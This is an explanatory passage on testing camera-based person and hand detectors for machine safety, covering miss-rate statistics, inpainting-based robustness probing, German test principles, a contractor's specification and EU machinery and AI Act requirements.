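Here m is the number of frames per walk through the scene, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same walk. With 30 walks of 100 frames and a correlation of 0.8, the 3,000 frames count as about 37 independent trials, and the bound is about 8% instead of 0.1%.

A test without misses can't be used to estimate ρ, because it has no misses to compare. The cautious choice is to count each walk as one trial, which succeeds if the alarm sounds in time. Even 3,000 walks provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials if the same tester makes them all in the same jacket on the same afternoon.

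Random tests can miss deliberate attacks because an attacker's choices have no fixed probability. Suppose one printed pattern in a million hides a person from the detector. A test of 3,000 random patterns has only a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who computes that pattern can wear it every day.

The 3/n rule still works for one fixed pattern, for example to estimate how often that pattern fools the detector at randomly chosen distances and angles. The rule gives no bound for untried patterns. If testers fail to fool a detector, they should report what they knew about the model, how long they searched and whether they also tried to evade its run-time monitor.

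### Building a test from the conditions of use

The standard corruptions described earlier, such as noise and blur, are the same for every site. A test for a particular machine starts instead with its operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting*, present SemProbe, a free tool for building such tests. Most of the team works at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Their example is a camera above a dimension saw, a large table saw for cutting panels. The detector looks for hands, so that the saw can go into a safe state when one comes near the blade. Collecting real pictures of hands close to a running blade would be dangerous, so SemProbe changes existing pictures:

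1. The user uploads pictures from the workplace.
2. The user marks the area to change with a brush, or describes it in words and lets two other networks find it.
3. The user picks a condition from a catalogue with four parts (actors, activities, environment and sensors) or writes a description.
4. An image generator redraws only the marked area, for example with a glove on the hand. This technique is called inpainting.
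5. The detector runs on the new picture, and the tool shows its boxes and scores beside those for the original.

The generator runs on a single consumer graphics card, so the pictures do not have to leave the factory. SemProbe also stores the inputs and results, which lets an inspector trace each finding.

The table gives the reported changes for a YOLOv10 hand detector at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

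| Inserted condition | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-resistant glove | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Motion blur on the hand | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Heavy sawdust | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Low light | −0.12 | −0.20 |

If these are differences in percentage points, a detector that found 95 of 100 bare hands on a clean table would find only 56 in heavy sawdust. A test with ordinary blur could have missed this weakness. Steckhan and colleagues give neither the number of pictures nor the original precision and recall, so the size of the drop is uncertain. They mention glare as a condition that matters for safety but report no result for it.

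Conditions also occur together. Four conditions with four levels each give 256 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times would take 768,000 trials. A common shortcut is to cover every pair of levels from different conditions, which takes as few as 16 combinations here. This is a good way to look for weaknesses, such as gloves in low light, but it doesn't measure how often the detector will miss a hand during real work.

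### What generated pictures can prove

A generated picture can show that a detector has a weakness. If a person can plainly see a gloved hand in the picture but the detector misses it, the installer has good reason to film their own hand in the same kind of glove, with the saw switched off. A failure on that footage confirms the problem.

A miss rate on generated pictures is much harder to interpret. The generator may draw a type of glove that doesn't exist or sawdust that hides the hand completely. It may also change the shape of the hand, so that the original ground-truth box no longer fits. Inpainting can also leave faint artefacts that the detector reacts to. A useful control is to have the generator redraw the same bare hand on a clean table. Any drop in detection on that picture comes from the inpainting itself.

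Success on generated pictures proves even less. The motion-blur result could mean that the detector handles blur well or that the generator added very little of it. Zero misses in 3,000 generated pictures also doesn't support an upper bound of one in a thousand on the real saw's miss rate, because the pictures aren't a random sample of what its camera will see. A redrawn still picture also omits how sensor noise and compression would change a real scene with the same sawdust.

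### The German test for person-detection cameras

*Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), known as GS-BAU-71, sets out a test with real people. It comes from DGUV Test, the testing and certification network of Germany's statutory accident insurers. An earlier edition, *Grundsätze für die Prüfung von Personenerkennungssystemen für Erdbaumaschinen* (2023), covered only earth-moving machinery.

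The machine stands still during the test, and the testers cover and uncover the camera before checking each detection. This presumably stops the system from relying on an earlier sighting.

| Part of the test | Minimum number of places | What varies | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in full view | 20 | Standing or kneeling, direction, with or without helmet and high-visibility clothing | Detection and warning every time |
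| Person about one third hidden | 10 | Direction, type of cover, the same clothing | Detection and warning every time |
| Cylinder about the size of a barrel | 10 | With or without a high-visibility vest | No detection as a person and no warning |

The poses are well chosen, since detectors easily miss kneeling and partly hidden people. But the two tests with people consist of between 60 and 200 trials, depending on how the testers combine places, poses and clothing. Even if all the trials were independent, 60 successes would be compatible with a miss rate of 5%, and 200 with one of 1.5%. Twenty cylinder trials without a false detection would be compatible with a false detection in about one case in seven.

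Tests under GS-BAU-71 largely exclude damaged images. The light must be between 50 and 80,000 lux, and there must be no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. Testers check artificial light only by sampling. The operator must get a clearly visible warning when person detection has stopped working, for example because of the weather, but the document gives no detection rate for this warning.

The detection time must not exceed 300 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 45 centimetres in that time. Testers may take the detection time from the manufacturer's documents, but they also check that there is no noticeable delay.

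GS-BAU-71 is not a law, but BG BAU, the accident insurer for the German construction industry, subsidises only person-detection cameras that an accredited body has tested under it, according to BG BAU's *Kamerabasierte Personenerkennungsysteme Anforderungen*.

### A purchaser's specification

Large customers also set their own requirements. The *Human Form Recognition Camera Specification* (2026) from the British construction company Balfour Beatty covers cameras on excavators, dumpers and similar machines. It requires a "detection accuracy above 95%" and detection in light as low as 0.1 lux, 1/500 of the lower limit in GS-BAU-71.

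The specification does not define accuracy. If it means recall, the system may miss one person in 20. If it means the share of frames that the system judges correctly, a detector that never reports anyone could pass, since it would be right in 98% of the frames if people appeared in only 2% of them. The specification also does not state whether the 95% applies at 0.1 lux.

Its requirements for faults are more concrete. The system must check itself at start-up, notice an obscured camera and report problems to the operator. From March 2027, the operator must also confirm that they have understood an error before starting work. Balfour Beatty also requires a test for difficult scenes, developed with the vehicle-testing company MIRA, but the public document doesn't include the test's criteria.

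### Warning someone and stopping a machine

The cameras in this specification warn the driver and people on foot but do not stop the machine. People on foot remain responsible for staying out of its danger zone. A 5% miss rate may be tolerable in such a warning aid, but not in the only protection against a robot arm.

DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026), known as GS-BAU-70, instead classifies systems by what they do and whether the machine's safety relies on them.

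| Class | What it does | Example | Functional safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Informs | Camera picture for the driver | Automatic fault detection, no set safety level |
| B | Warns | Alert that a person is near | As for A |
| C | Intervenes in addition to the required protection | Braking for a person, hand detection on a saw | No set safety level, but the design must take functional safety into account |
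| D | Intervenes as part of the required protection | The same functions, if safety relies on them | All applicable requirements |
| E | Works fully automatically, and the user cannot override it | Driverless operation | Outside GS-BAU-70 |

The hand detector on the saw can therefore be in class C even though it stops the blade. The saw still needs its normal guards, and the user remains responsible. If a manufacturer removed a required guard because the saw had a camera, the camera would become part of the required protection, and a test under GS-BAU-70 alone would not be enough.

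Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. ISO 13849-1 grades it by performance level (PL), from a to e, while IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use safety integrity levels (SIL). Each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures. PL d and SIL 2 require fewer than one per million hours. Proving this by testing alone would mean running a machine for about three million hours, or more than 340 years, without a failure, so engineers calculate the rate from the known reliability of the parts, the use of duplicated channels and the system's ability to detect faults automatically.

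This method does not work well for a neural network. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, explain that safety engineering has assumed that only hardware fails randomly and has treated software failures as systematic errors. A trained detector can miss a worker even though no part is broken and no programmer made a mistake, and a certificate for the computer that runs it does not show how often this happens. If someone enters the danger zone once an hour and the detector misses one person in a thousand, the protection fails on average once in 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times the failure rate that PL d allows.

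Mattiuzzo and colleagues considered a person detector acceptable under the EU's old machinery rules if it only added an acoustic warning to adequate guards. Their example of an unacceptable system was a vehicle whose speed control depended on opaque, continuously learning software, because no proven method could assess its risk. As an alternative, they discuss a structured argument from many pieces of evidence. Such an argument can make a strong case for safety but cannot prove it absolutely, and the criteria for such arguments would have to be shown to be complete and reliable.

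Even an additional aid can do harm if its users come to rely on it. Suppose a driver working alone misses 10% of the people near his machine. A camera warns him about people he has overlooked, and he always responds. The table assumes that his misses and the camera's are independent.

| Invented case | Camera finds 95% | Camera finds 15%, in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Driver still misses 10% by himself | 0.5% missed by both | 8.5% missed by both |
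| Driver looks less and misses 50% by himself | 2.5% missed by both | 42.5% missed by both |

In clear weather, the camera helps even an inattentive driver. In fog, that driver overlooks four times as many people with the camera as without it, unless the system warns him that fog is blocking the camera's view.

### What EU law requires of machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Annex III of the new regulation requires control systems to withstand "intended and unintended external influences", including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that lead to danger. Hardware or logic faults must not cause a hazardous situation, and protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command.

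For a camera that guards a robot, the last requirement suggests that the robot must stop when fog or dirt blocks the camera's view. The manufacturer therefore needs a reliable way to detect when this happens. Annex III also has a section on "protection against corruption", but it covers tampering with software, data and connections, not image noise or blur.

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to keep it throughout their lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the law separates unintended causes from deliberate ones. Fog and compression damage therefore come under robustness, and an adversarial patch under cybersecurity. Article 15 does not define "appropriate".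 It leaves the details to technical standards and provides for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

Those standards are late. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

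The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the AI concerned. It notes that the actual effect depends on the wording the Commission chooses.

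A manufacturer who sells a camera guard in February 2027 will have to meet the general requirements on faults and external influences, but no AI-specific rule on robustness will apply yet.

### Which camera alarms are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product's safety. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would be dangerous. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

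The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. The component must be sold separately and perform a safety function, and its failure must endanger people. A warning camera could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation, especially if the machine is already safe without it.

An outside assessment is compulsory for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, according to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law. It is unclear whether this covers most detectors, which stop learning before they leave the factory. One could argue that their behaviour no longer evolves, or that it evolved during training and the same risks remain. The regulation's main list of definitions does not include the phrase, so a manufacturer should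 settle the question with an assessment body early.

| Camera alarm | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Stops a robot and replaces a required guard | Safety component; high-risk if it needs an outside assessment |
| Adds a warning on an excavator | Disputable as a safety component; high-risk only if it also needs an outside assessment |
| Finds intruders or weapons without identifying anyone | Usually not high-risk |
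| Records which workers lack helmets and helps to evaluate them | High-risk as a system for monitoring employees |
| Protects the operation of a power or water supply | High-risk if it is a safety component of that supply |

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification and decisions about employees. A detector that reports only "gun" does not clearly match any of them (third row), which may seem surprising after the armed police response at Kenwood High School. A wireless camera also doesn't become high-risk merely because its radio needs an outside assessment.

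A supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk model before the duties begin can also keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It isn't clear whether retraining a detector to work better in fog would count as a significant change. If it did, some suppliers might delay such improvements.

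### Setting a number for damaged pictures

None of these laws, test principles or specifications sets a maximum miss rate for foggy, noisy or compressed video. A single figure would be hard to justify, because a saw and a car park need different levels of protection and "fog" has no fixed density. Without one, a manufacturer has to derive a limit from its own risk assessment.

Suppose people enter a robot's danger zone 2,500 times a year, 5% of them in poor light. The detector misses one person in a thousand in good light and one in five in poor light:

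good light: 2,375 × 0.001 ≈ 2.4 missed entries a year

poor light: 125 × 0.2 = 25 missed entries a year

More than nine tenths of the misses come from the twentieth of entries that happen in poor light. Eliminating every miss in good light would prevent only two or three of the 27, whereas lowering the miss rate in poor light to 1% would prevent about 24. Supporting that 1% rate takes about 300 independent trials in poor light without a miss, a tenth of the number needed to support a rate of 0.1% in good light.
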